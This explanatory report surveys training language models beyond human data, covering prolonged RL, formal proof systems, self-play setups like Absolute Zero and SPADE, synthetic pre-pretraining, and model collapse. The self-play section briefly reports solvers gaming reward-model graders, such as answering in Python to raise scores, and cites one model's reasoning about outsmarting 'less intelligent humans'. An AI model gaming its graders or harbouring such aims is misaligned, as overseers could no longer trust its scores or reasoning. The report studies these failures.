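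Longer training seems to help on some tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey, reports that the 2025 experiment ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) found continued gains beyond the base model on some difficult programming tasks and on some tasks unlike its training problems, but a plateau on others. The survey suggests that many of the conflicting results arise because base models differ in how well pretraining prepared them for the task.

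Gains in mathematics don't always carry over to other subjects. The survey describes experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on example solutions did. But in other work, the reasoning that models learned from checkable problems helped much less with general questions, and some gains on optimisation puzzles came from superficial shortcuts.

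The 2026 results weaken the claim that a base model's pass@256 is a fixed upper bound on what it can solve after further training. They fit better with the view that a model learns to solve more problems by performing familiar steps more reliably and combining them, while too much practice on the same problems narrows the range of approaches it tries. None of the results clearly shows a model gaining a skill that had no basis in its pretraining.

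### What research-level mathematics adds

AI systems have also begun to work on mathematics beyond competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Aristotle and AxiomProver have each formalised solutions to open Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This means writing the solutions in Lean so that a computer can check them, which is a separate task from discovering them. People were closely involved in some other projects. Two experts worked with Numina-Lean-Agent to formalise the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, and one mathematician guided another system for ten days through a result in mathematical physics.

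When a system finds a correct solution that nobody had published, the result is strong evidence that human answers don't limit what AI can produce, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning gave the model a new ability. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of proving a theorem on each attempt. With 50,000 attempts and a proof checker to identify any correct proof, it will find one more than 99% of the time. The same result could come from a better base model, from reinforcement learning that raised the odds, or from more attempts.

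These systems also include more than a single trained model. Aristotle, for example, combines a model trained to search for proofs with a tree-search algorithm and a separate process for reasoning in ordinary language. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and number of attempts, and know what both models had trained on. Outsiders can't do this when a developer keeps its base model and training recipe private.

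## Can models set their own problems through self-play?

Language models can improve by writing and solving their own problems, but when a model works entirely alone, the gains usually stop after a few rounds. Two projects from 2026 kept useful training going much longer. One gave the problem-writing model unsolved theorems to work towards, and the other gave it human-written documents to draw on. Self-play comes from board games, where a program needs neither target problems nor human documents.

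### Why board games suit self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself, starting with random moves. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, a search algorithm runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that the network rates as probable or that have done well in the simulations so far. Because the search looks ahead, the move it selects is usually better than the one the network alone rates highest.

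The network then learns to imitate the search and to predict the winner. For each position, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) defines the loss as

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the final result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, p(a) is the network's probability, and π(a) reflects how often the search tried that move. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search provides better moves to imitate.

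AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win. AlphaZero (2018) applied the same approach to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

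A short program can list every legal move in Go and determine the winner without error, so grading each game correctly takes almost no computation. In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the player, and as they improve, they reach new and harder positions. Winning is the whole aim, so a player can't raise its reward without getting better at the game.

Language tasks lack most of these conditions. Even when a program can grade the answers, no opponent's move creates the next problem, so someone has to write each problem. A language model also typically chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, while a Go board has 361 points.

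### Proposer, solver and verifier

Self-play for language models usually involves three roles. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it, and a verifier grades the attempt. One model can take all three roles under different instructions, or a program can do the grading.

A model can set itself problems that it can't solve, because some problems are much easier to create than to solve. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is very hard. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that this difference is what lets a model train a stronger version of itself.

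*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses short computer programs in this way. The proposer writes a program and an input, and running the program gives the output. For example, a program might return the second-largest number in a list, so the input [4, 9, 2] gives 4. The system then hides one of the three parts to make a task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
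- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that works. Any list whose second-largest number is 4 would pass.
- In induction, it sees examples of inputs and outputs, and writes the program.

Running the code provides a correct answer even when the proposer could not have worked it out. The solver earns a reward for each correct attempt. The proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right, and otherwise earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, and one solved in six of eight earns it 0.25. This favours tasks that are hard but possible. Training then updates the single model that plays both roles, and the cycle repeats.

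Zhao and colleagues reported that self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the self-play tasks were all about code. The model had presumably learned a good deal of mathematics in pretraining, so self-play may mainly have improved how it applied that knowledge.

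*R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) removed the code checker. A challenger model writes mathematics questions, a solver answers each one many times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. The challenger gets the highest reward when about half the solver's answers match the most common one. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the questions got harder, the share for which the most common answer was actually correct fell from 79% to 63% by the third round.

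*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to everyday requests, which often have no single correct answer. A separate reward model scores the solver's responses. The solver learns to raise the score, while the challenger, which is the same model with a different prompt, learns to lower it. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 40.6% of comparisons with its original version, as judged by GPT-4o. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of existing requests achieved 40.9%. The original would win a third of comparisons with itself, since wins, losses and ties are equally common.

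Only the requests are "data-free", because the reward model brings in judgements from outside the game. The challenger's requests also became strange. After 500 rounds, one sampled request was about how Montessori classrooms differ from ordinary ones. After 1,000, another was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a single 12-litre scuba tank. Such a request will probably lower the score, but mostly because nobody could fulfil it.

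### How the loops break down

A solver's success rate measures how hard a problem is but not whether practising it is useful. Liu and colleagues collected reports of the consequences. In Absolute Zero, the proposer tended to produce programs that simply return their input. R-Zero and Dr. Zero, a related system for search tasks, peaked early and then declined. Another project needed carefully tuned prompts to keep its problems reasonable.

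An earlier method called SPIN declined for a different reason. It trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own, then repeats the process with the improved model's answers. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SPIN's average score peaked in the second round. As the model's answers approach the human ones, the difference that SPIN optimises disappears. Their alternative, which scores the two kinds of answer separately, stayed stable. They also proved that, at best, it matches the distribution of human answers, so it can use human data more efficiently but isn't designed to go beyond it.

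Self-play loops also drift when a model does the grading. With one reward model, Kuba and colleagues found that the solver answered most requests in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful. They added a second score, based on the original model checking each exchange against seven criteria such as clarity and usefulness. They said training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But the second score improved the final result only slightly, since the version without it had already won 40.1% of comparisons.

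A written rubric can make a grader much harder to fool. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine graders on 150 examples where length, formatting or tone could mislead them. On average, the graders chose correctly between 36% and 54% of the time without a rubric, and between 64% and 84% with one. The examples were deliberately difficult, but a solver may find such weaknesses in its grader by itself during training.

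A model can also produce worrying reasoning and still give a correct final answer. Yu and colleagues cite an Absolute Zero model that wrote that it aimed to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One passage doesn't establish a trend, but a checker that only runs code would not penalise it.

### More data without more to learn

Liu and colleagues argue that the early plateaus all occur because the loop keeps adding data without adding anything the model can learn. They measure learnable content using epiplexity, the amount of reusable structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data. To estimate it, they train an observer model on a set of tasks and add up how much better it predicts each token after training than it did at first sight. Text that was easy to predict from the start adds little to the total. Random noise also adds little, unless the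 model memorises it.

Their first experiment used Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. Induction tasks contained substantially more learnable structure than the other two. Stronger proposers also produced tasks with more learnable structure. Tasks from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had the least, those from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had more, and those from the newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the most. The measured amount of structure rose and then fell as the observer got larger. The team believes the largest observers memorised the tasks instead of learning their patterns.

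The second experiment ran the self-play loop for several rounds and measured the data from each round. The amount of learnable structure fluctuated sharply instead of rising. The solver also got worse, and the proposer's tasks became less varied.

These results fit the diagnosis but don't prove it, because repetitive problems could both lower the measure and harm the solver. The experiments were small, and few other researchers have tested epiplexity. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that data can contain plenty of learnable structure that doesn't help with the task.

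They propose three remedies. The first is to pass the solver's improvements back to the proposer and verifier while preserving the difference in difficulty between the roles. If the proposer and verifier don't keep up, the solver soon has nothing left to learn from them. A developer could, for instance, take a strong solver's programs and have a model write problems that those programs solve, which may produce harder problems than the proposer would have invented.

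The second remedy is to increase the model's capacity as training continues, by adding parameters or allowing longer reasoning. Otherwise the proposer may write problems whose solutions are too long for the solver to finish, and the solver would learn little from failing.

The third remedy is to bring in outside information. A proposer could turn the solver's mistakes into search queries, retrieve relevant documents and write tasks that require them. Liu and colleagues doubt that a fixed collection of documents would be enough, because the loop would eventually exhaust it. They did not test a system with all three remedies, but longer experiments by other teams are relevant to parts of the proposal.

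### Theorem proving with a guide

In theorem proving, grading is not a problem because the Lean proof checker verifies proofs automatically. *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025) trains one model both to write new statements, based on theorems it has already proved, and to prove them. It rewards the model for writing statements that it can only just prove. After generating about 51 billion tokens, the system had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method.

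Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to keep this kind of training productive for longer. They chose 3,323 target problems in Lean, mostly translations of school, competition and undergraduate questions, and started with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had already been trained on Lean proofs. In each round, a proposer wrote a simpler, related problem for every target the solver had not yet proved. The solver then attempted each target and each new problem eight times.

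A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores the new problems. Problems that would help with the target and have a simple conclusion score high, and very convoluted ones score zero. The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, so a problem needs to do well on both to earn a high reward.

After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. But the small model had made 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on those same targets, so ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point is a better comparison. That method left 1,346 of the problems unsolved after 4 million attempts, and self-play solved almost 10% of those within 8 million attempts. The experiment shows that a model can work its way towards particular hard problems, but the team did not test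 whether it got better at other mathematics.

The team also estimated where progress would end by fitting a curve to the share of problems solved so far. The curve levels off at 67.1%, 7% higher than the one for ordinary reinforcement learning does. This type of curve always levels off, so the fit can estimate where a limit would be but can't show that one exists.

Without the targets and the Guide, the proposer still wrote plenty of difficult problems, but self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing only the Guide lowered the estimated limit to 65.5%, a small drop given that refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the estimate by about 1.1 points. The effect on the problems was much clearer. More than 80% came to have conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to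 nearly ten times the usual length.

Keeping the proposer fixed, as AlphaProof does, prevented this decline in quality, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write. The solver's training method also mattered. One popular algorithm made the solver's attempts so similar that it solved most problems either every time or never, which left the proposer with almost no reward to learn from.

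### Environments that change with the learner

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, had the proposer write complete environments instead of single questions. Each is a Python program that responds to the solver's actions and awards a score. A simple example is a word-guessing game that gives feedback after every guess. The model also writes a hint for each environment and plays with and without it. Part of the proposer's reward is

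average score with the hint − average score without it.

A large difference means that the solver can do the task with some help but not yet alone. In an environment about audio, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65. The difference is close to zero when the solver succeeds without help or fails even with it. The rest of the reward goes to environments that the solver succeeds in about half the time. To keep the tasks varied, the proposer works from passages in 15,000 mathematics and science documents and from a memory of earlier environments with useful hints.

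After 400 training steps, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight tests outside its training had risen from 50.2% to 58.3%. Training on the best fixed set of environments raised the average only to 53.0%. Most of the gain came from four sets of automatically generated reasoning puzzles, where scores rose by about 13 points on average. Scores on the other four tests, which covered competition mathematics, science and programming, rose by about 3 points on average. The puzzles probably have more in common with the training games.

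The best average was 53.5% without the documents and 53.2% without the memory. Both versions peaked around step 111 and then declined. The version without documents once wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Every 100 environments contained the equivalent of 68 distinct ones with the documents and 4 without them, according to a standard measure of variety.

A version with the documents but without the memory or any training for the proposer scored 40.5%, well below the original model, so training on self-made problems can make a model worse. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a fixed set of environments in advance, also using the documents. Training on these raised the average to 53.0%, peaking at around step 175. The solver thus gained less from a much stronger proposer than from a weaker one that adapted to the solver, although the GPT-5.5 version also lacked the memory.

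### How long the gains last

| Method | Length of training | Gain | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, tested by Wang and colleagues | A few rounds | Best result in round 2 | Declining |
| Training on a model's own unchecked answers, reported by Yu and colleagues | More than 3 rounds | From 45.3 to 50.6 on mathematics tests by round 3 (7 billion parameters) | Little further gain, or a loss |
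| STP | About 51 billion generated tokens | 28.5% of LeanWorkbook proved, against 13.2% before | Behind Bailey and colleagues' method after about 1 million attempts |
| Bailey and colleagues | More than 200 rounds | Estimated limit 7% above ordinary reinforcement learning | Still solving new problems, with an estimated limit of 67.1% |
| SPADE | 400 steps | From 50.2% to 58.3% | Gains held, but no claim that they were still growing |

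The rows are not directly comparable, because a round ranges from one update to training on a whole new dataset. The fourth row counts every problem solved at any time, so its total could never fall. The share of targets solved within eight attempts in a single round also rose steadily, which is better evidence that the solver kept its abilities.

The two longest-lasting methods support the call for outside information. Human material seems to help even before training begins. When Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 requests without examples, the most varied set contained the equivalent of about 12 distinct kinds of request. Prompts that drew on a pool of 175 example tasks raised this to about 29.

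The other remedies from Liu, Qi and colleagues seem less urgent, at least at this scale. Neither project enlarged its model during training, and SPADE used the same document collection throughout. But SPADE ran for only 400 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so a longer run might still exhaust the documents or the model's capacity. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a Guide that also learns, since the problems that help a solver will change as it improves. The SPADE team also accepts that its proposer can't write environments more complex than its base model can express.

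## What can a model learn from data with no human content?

A model can learn general patterns, such as nesting and copying, from sequences that a simple program generates, and it then learns human language faster. In published tests, mostly on models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, training briefly on such sequences first reduced the amount of ordinary text needed by roughly a fifth to two fifths. But generated sequences can't teach a model facts about the world, which have to come from people or measuring instruments.

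The language models that set their own problems in the experiments above had all trained on human text beforehand. The models below start with random parameters.

### What brackets have in common with English

Human language and sequences of brackets can both be recursive, meaning that clauses can contain other clauses and brackets can contain other brackets. In "The keys that the man lost were on the table", the verb "were" agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "man", so to predict it, a model has to keep track of the subject while reading the clause in between. Similarly, in a sequence such as ([]), it has to keep track of which brackets are still open. Copying also occurs in both kinds of data. A surname that appears once in a news story will probably appear again, and a model can predict it by looking back.

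Researchers use this overlap in a brief stage called pre-pretraining, in which a new model learns to predict abstract sequences before it sees any text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues compared four artificial languages on models with 160 million parameters. The best one used many types of bracket, which all had to close but could cross each other, as in ([)]. It worked best at about 30 million tokens, the smallest amount they tried, and much larger amounts did harm.

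A model with a billion parameters reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens of web text. A second model, trained on brackets before the text, reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

The rule behind the sequences mattered. Random strings made the models worse, and strings that imitated the brackets' short-range statistics without following the rule helped less than strings that followed it. Attention heads are the parts of the network that use information from earlier tokens, and after training on text, the model still relied on many of the heads it had used for brackets.

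### Grids that follow a hidden rule

Brackets offer little variety, so *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a richer source, cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at the same time, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. The paper used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible states per cell, and a small random neural network supplied a new rule for every sequence. A model can predict the next grid well only if it works out the rule from the earlier grids.

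After 164 million tokens of this, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters were then trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Most ended with a perplexity 4% to 6% lower than models that had skipped the first stage, and they reached those models' final loss 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. A 6% drop in perplexity is a reduction in loss of about 0.06. On reasoning tests with 32 attempts per problem, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, while the improvement in programming was not statistically significant.

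The automata also worked better as a first stage than ten times as much ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a new model trained on text first learns shallow regularities, such as which words often occur together, whereas each automaton requires it to infer a rule. When they reset parts of the network before the text stage, resetting the attention layers did the most damage. The best automata for code produced simpler patterns than the best ones for web text. With ten or more cell states, the benefit peaked at an intermediate amount of data.

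Very small amounts of data with no human content can improve a model. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports gains for models with up to 1.3 billion parameters when the first 0.1% to 0.3% of training used data from formal languages and other simple algorithms.

### Does the benefit last in larger models?

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good starting point still matters once a model has read a lot of text. They used models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Training first on crossing brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens at 3 billion parameters, and it still helped at 7 billion.

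Test scores improved modestly. Averaged over ten benchmarks and four mixes of text, the gain was 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. With one of the mixes, scores did not improve at the two larger sizes. Most of the results come from single runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text made little difference, which suggests that the extra training steps did not cause the improvement.

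These experiments also cast doubt on the idea that a model learns something like grammar from brackets. Models that were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones did not consistently score higher on other tests. The only abstract tasks that raised a model's other scores were those that improved its ability to retrieve information from much earlier in a text. This is consistent with the automaton experiments, where attention was important.

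The idea that such data helps by giving a model practice in retrieval is harder to reconcile with a result from Hu and colleagues. They found that training on strings followed by exact copies did not help, although copying is direct practice in retrieval. Their explanation is that the kind of model they trained struggles to learn a way of copying exactly that works at any length. A useful exercise may have to involve retrieval and also be something the model can properly learn.

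### From random noise to random programs

Designing exercises by hand limits a model to the patterns its designers thought of. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tried to avoid this by feeding random characters through neural networks with random parameters, then feeding much of the output through further random networks. The computation creates patterns to learn, which pure noise lacks. In Bloem's comparison, a monkey at a computer is far more likely to produce Shakespeare than a monkey at a typewriter, because it only has to happen to type a program that prints the plays.

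He trained models on about 20 million such sequences, then tested them on Wikipedia, a German book and program code, none of which was in their training data. The models predicted this text better than a simple method that counts which characters follow which, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The models still failed at some simple patterns, such as six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse.

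Bloem then trained one of the models, which represents each token with 512 numbers, on real Wikipedia text or code. It reached about the same final loss as a model that started from scratch, but roughly a million sequences sooner. That comparison doesn't count the 20 million synthetic sequences the model had already trained on, so the synthetic training is worthwhile only if many later models reuse it.

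Random programs are a wasteful source of training data because most do nothing interesting. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes an alternative, an automated search for programs whose output prepares a network for a particular dataset. A program found for Wikipedia text also helped on three other datasets, where it beat standard procedural data but only tied with a program written by a person.

### Self-play with no starting data

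Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, made the search part of training. Their system has two small models, a generator and a learner, which both start with random parameters. In each round, the generator writes programs, a virtual machine runs them, and the learner trains to predict their output one byte at a time.

The programs use a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations. In principle, it can express any computation. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so the generator can begin by writing nonsense. One program it wrote, `+[.++]`, adds 1 to a memory cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, which produces 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

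The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because random bytes are as difficult as data can be and teach nothing. The researchers instead compared what a new sequence would teach the learner with what it had recently been learning. For each sequence, the gradient g gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each parameter. The reward is

| Σ s × g × (θ_past − θ_now) |

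summed over all parameters, where θ_past is a parameter's value halfway through the training so far, θ_now is its current value, and s is the step size that the training algorithm uses for it.

Suppose the learner has two parameters, with step sizes of 1. Since the halfway point, one has fallen by 0.4 and the other has not moved. A sequence with gradients of 2 and 0 gets a reward of 0.8. A sequence of noise with gradients of 0 and 5 gets no reward, because its large gradient is unrelated to what the learner has been learning. A sequence that the learner has almost mastered, with gradients of 0.01 and 0, gets 0.004. The reward is therefore higher for sequences that the learner can't yet predict well but that extend something it has begun to learn.

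By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci numbers, geometric sequences, and quadratic and cubic sequences. The team also drew 164 million programs at random and found none that printed these sequences, although 1,526 printed arithmetic sequences like the one above.

The choice of reward explains only part of the improvement. In tests with a million parameters, the learner's loss on web text was 5.34 bits per byte, compared with 7.75 for a learner trained on random programs and 8 for guessing evenly among all bytes. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs, so that they no longer reflected which programs were useful, the loss was 5.96, which is still about three quarters of the improvement over random programs. Much of the benefit probably came from other parts of the method, such as replaying old programs and making small changes to them.

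### How the gains scaled

The team tested the learners on natural data without training them on any. As compute increased, the loss followed a power law:

L = E + A × compute^(−b)

The fitted curve flattens out at E, and it approaches E faster when b is larger. The team compared its values of b with published ones for models trained directly on each kind of data.

| Data | b from self-play | b from training on such data |
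|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.066–0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio | 0.141–0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C program code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

With a b of 0.123, ten times as much compute removes about 25% of the loss above E. Models trained on random programs improved far more slowly. Models trained on sequences from hand-designed grammars, which build in the nested structure of language, did better on text and code than those trained on self-play, but worse on images, music and speech.

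The value of b describes how quickly a model approaches its own E, which is higher for a model that has never seen the data. Similar values of b therefore do not mean that self-play works as well as training on real data. The value also depends on how the data is stored. The two values for photographs, for example, come from the same images with the colour values in a different order.

The learner could also pick up new tasks from examples in its input. After enough examples, it reversed strings and looked up items in a list with almost 100% accuracy. Given pairs of numbers and their sums, it began by copying earlier numbers, then gradually learned to add. Models trained on random programs or on the hand-designed grammars could not learn all of the tasks.

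All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so nobody knows whether the curves continue at useful sizes. "Zero data" describes only the training. Cowsik and colleagues used loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the results on those two datasets were not fully independent tests. People also designed the programming language and its shortcuts.

### Universal structure and contingent information

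To explain why a model can improve on text it has never seen, the researchers split the data term in the standard scaling formula in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

As before, N is the number of parameters, and A, B, C and the exponents are constants. D_c is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts that could have been otherwise, such as the capital of Australia or the spelling of "knee". D_u is the amount of universal structure, meaning patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting. Human text supplies both, but self-play supplies only universal structure, so it shrinks the universal term and leaves the contingent term unchanged. If the contingent term adds 1 bit per byte to the loss and the universal term adds 2, self-play can lower the loss by at most 2 bits per byte.

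The formula also helps explain why two such different kinds of synthetic data can both work. Data from brackets and automata adds universal structure, while rewriting a web page helps a model absorb the contingent information already on it.

But this is an interpretation of the curves, and nobody has measured the two quantities separately. Taken literally, it also gives an infinite loss for a model with no contingent information, because it divides by zero. The researchers avoid this by treating the contingent term as a fixed constant.

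A model without stored facts can still use facts in its input. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model that was trained only on generic dynamics, never on real text, and inferred what it knew of a language from the passage it was given. This works only for information that fits in the input, and someone still has to provide that information.

### Measurements of the real world

Instruments can record facts that could have been otherwise, without anyone writing them down. If human DNA had a different sequence, a sequencing machine would produce different data, but the self-play system could have written exactly the same programs. A model therefore cannot learn the real sequence from generated data, however much of it there is.

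The DNA test, for example, used the standard human reference genome, which has eight symbols because each of the four bases can be in upper or lower case. Lower case marks repetitive stretches, so the case rarely changes from one symbol to the next. A predictor that assumed the case would not change and guessed evenly among the four bases would need only slightly more than 2 bits per symbol. The self-play learner with a million parameters needed 2.29. It had learned which symbols were in use, but this score is no evidence that it had learned anything about biology. Its steep improvement with compute may largely reflect the same easy patterns.

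The published values of b for models trained on DNA are much lower, at 0.01 to 0.06. If those curves have the same form, ten times as much compute removes only 2% to 13% of the loss above E. Models can therefore be slow to learn from recorded data even when it contains new facts. Recorded data also reflects human choices. The reference genome, for example, is a composite of more than one person's DNA that people assembled and annotated.

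Training on generated data first can shorten later training on recorded data. Cowsik and colleagues trained a self-play model with 24.4 million parameters on sound recordings. It converged after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for a model trained from scratch. For photographs, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end, so self-play mostly sped up convergence. These figures exclude the compute used for self-play.

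### What a simulator's errors cost

A simulator combines generated data with facts its designers supply. Bloem notes that researchers already use simulators to produce training data for self-driving cars and robots. A simulator can compute the consequences of known physics in millions of situations, including crashes too dangerous to stage. But while a program can apply the rules of Go perfectly, a simulated road is only as accurate as its designers' measurements and equations.

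Suppose a driving model trains on simulated roads with a friction coefficient of 0.8. At 20 metres per second, a car on such a road can stop in about 26 metres, so the model learns to brake 26 metres before an obstacle. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, the car would need 51 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. A few braking tests on a real wet road would reveal the mistake, but more training in the same simulator would not, because every simulated stop would still take about 26 metres.

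A developer can make the model more cautious by varying the friction between simulated drives. The model may then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads, and the developer still needs real measurements to know how slippery a road can get.

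## What is model collapse, and when does it happen?

Model collapse is a loss of quality or variety that builds up when models train on the output of earlier models. It reliably happens when each model trains only on the previous model's output. Keeping the original data in the training set usually stops the damage from growing without limit, although the synthetic data may still add nothing useful. Filtering out bad output can also help if the filter is independent of the model and tests the right thing.

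Errors accumulate when each model is trained on the previous model's output, because each one reproduces earlier errors and adds some of its own. By contrast, a simulator with the wrong friction value makes the same error every time.

### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

The best-known experiment comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each one, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another, repeating the process to a ninth generation.

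The team measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. OPT-125m scored 115 before any training on Wikipedia and 34 after training on the real articles. Models trained on generated text scored worse than 34 but still learned much of the task. The team reported a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or by 20 to 28 points. The first reading is hard to reconcile with the score of 34 after training on real articles.

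In a second version, the team mixed a random 10% of the original text into every generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including the original text.

The text deteriorated more visibly than the scores. Given a passage about who built medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled facts about architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and doubled perplexity.

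Shumailov and colleagues divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. They found signs of both changes in the generated text. The share of text to which the original model gave a high probability grew, but so did the share that the original model would almost never have produced.

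The experiment was harsher than ordinary use of synthetic data. The team added no new human text, didn't filter the output, and generated it with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. It removes some unusual text in every round, even if the model has learned its training data perfectly.

### Why rare cases go first

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. A dataset is a finite sample, a model may be unable to represent the true pattern, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. The finite sample alone is enough to cause collapse.

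Suppose one document in 10,000 contains a certain dialect word, and a model reproduces the frequency of every word perfectly. It writes a new dataset of 10,000 documents. The chance that none of them contains the word is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

If that happens, the next model is trained without the word and can't bring it back. The word might instead turn up two or three times by chance, but it can still disappear in a later round. A word this rare has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. A word found in one document in 100 has almost no chance of disappearing in that time, so the common vocabulary survives while the rare vocabulary shrinks.

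If the process continued forever, only one item would remain. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. In a real loop, a word's probability may never reach zero, but a word that a model writes once in a billion documents is effectively lost.

### How variety shrinks

Sampling error also reduces variety in measurements such as people's heights. Suppose heights follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with an average and a variance (a measure of spread). Someone draws 100 heights, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 heights from the new curve, and repeats.

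The usual method of fitting, maximum likelihood, measures the spread of the 100 heights around their own average. That average always sits at least as close to the sample as the true average does, so the method slightly underestimates the variance. With n samples per round,

expected variance after k rounds = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance.

With 100 samples per round, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round, so after 100 rounds it falls to 37% of the original (0.99^100). With 10,000 samples per round, it would still be at 99% after 100 rounds.

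Collapse happens even when the underestimate is corrected. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1 if every round uses the corrected formula and the same sample size. The expected variance stays constant, but only because a few chains with very large variance raise the average. A chain whose variance rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of its starting variance, and such losses accumulate. After 100 rounds with 100 samples each, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance. The fitted average also drifts further from the true one.

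### When the old data stays in the training set

These results assume that each new dataset replaces the last, but on the web, old pages mostly remain when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing data with accumulating it. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated as many stories as the collection contained. The next model trained either on those stories alone or on those stories plus all the earlier data.

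When new stories replaced old ones, loss on the original kind of story rose with each round, but when stories accumulated, it stayed level or fell. This held for every model size and at both temperature settings. When the data was replaced, loss rose faster at the lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable tokens more often.

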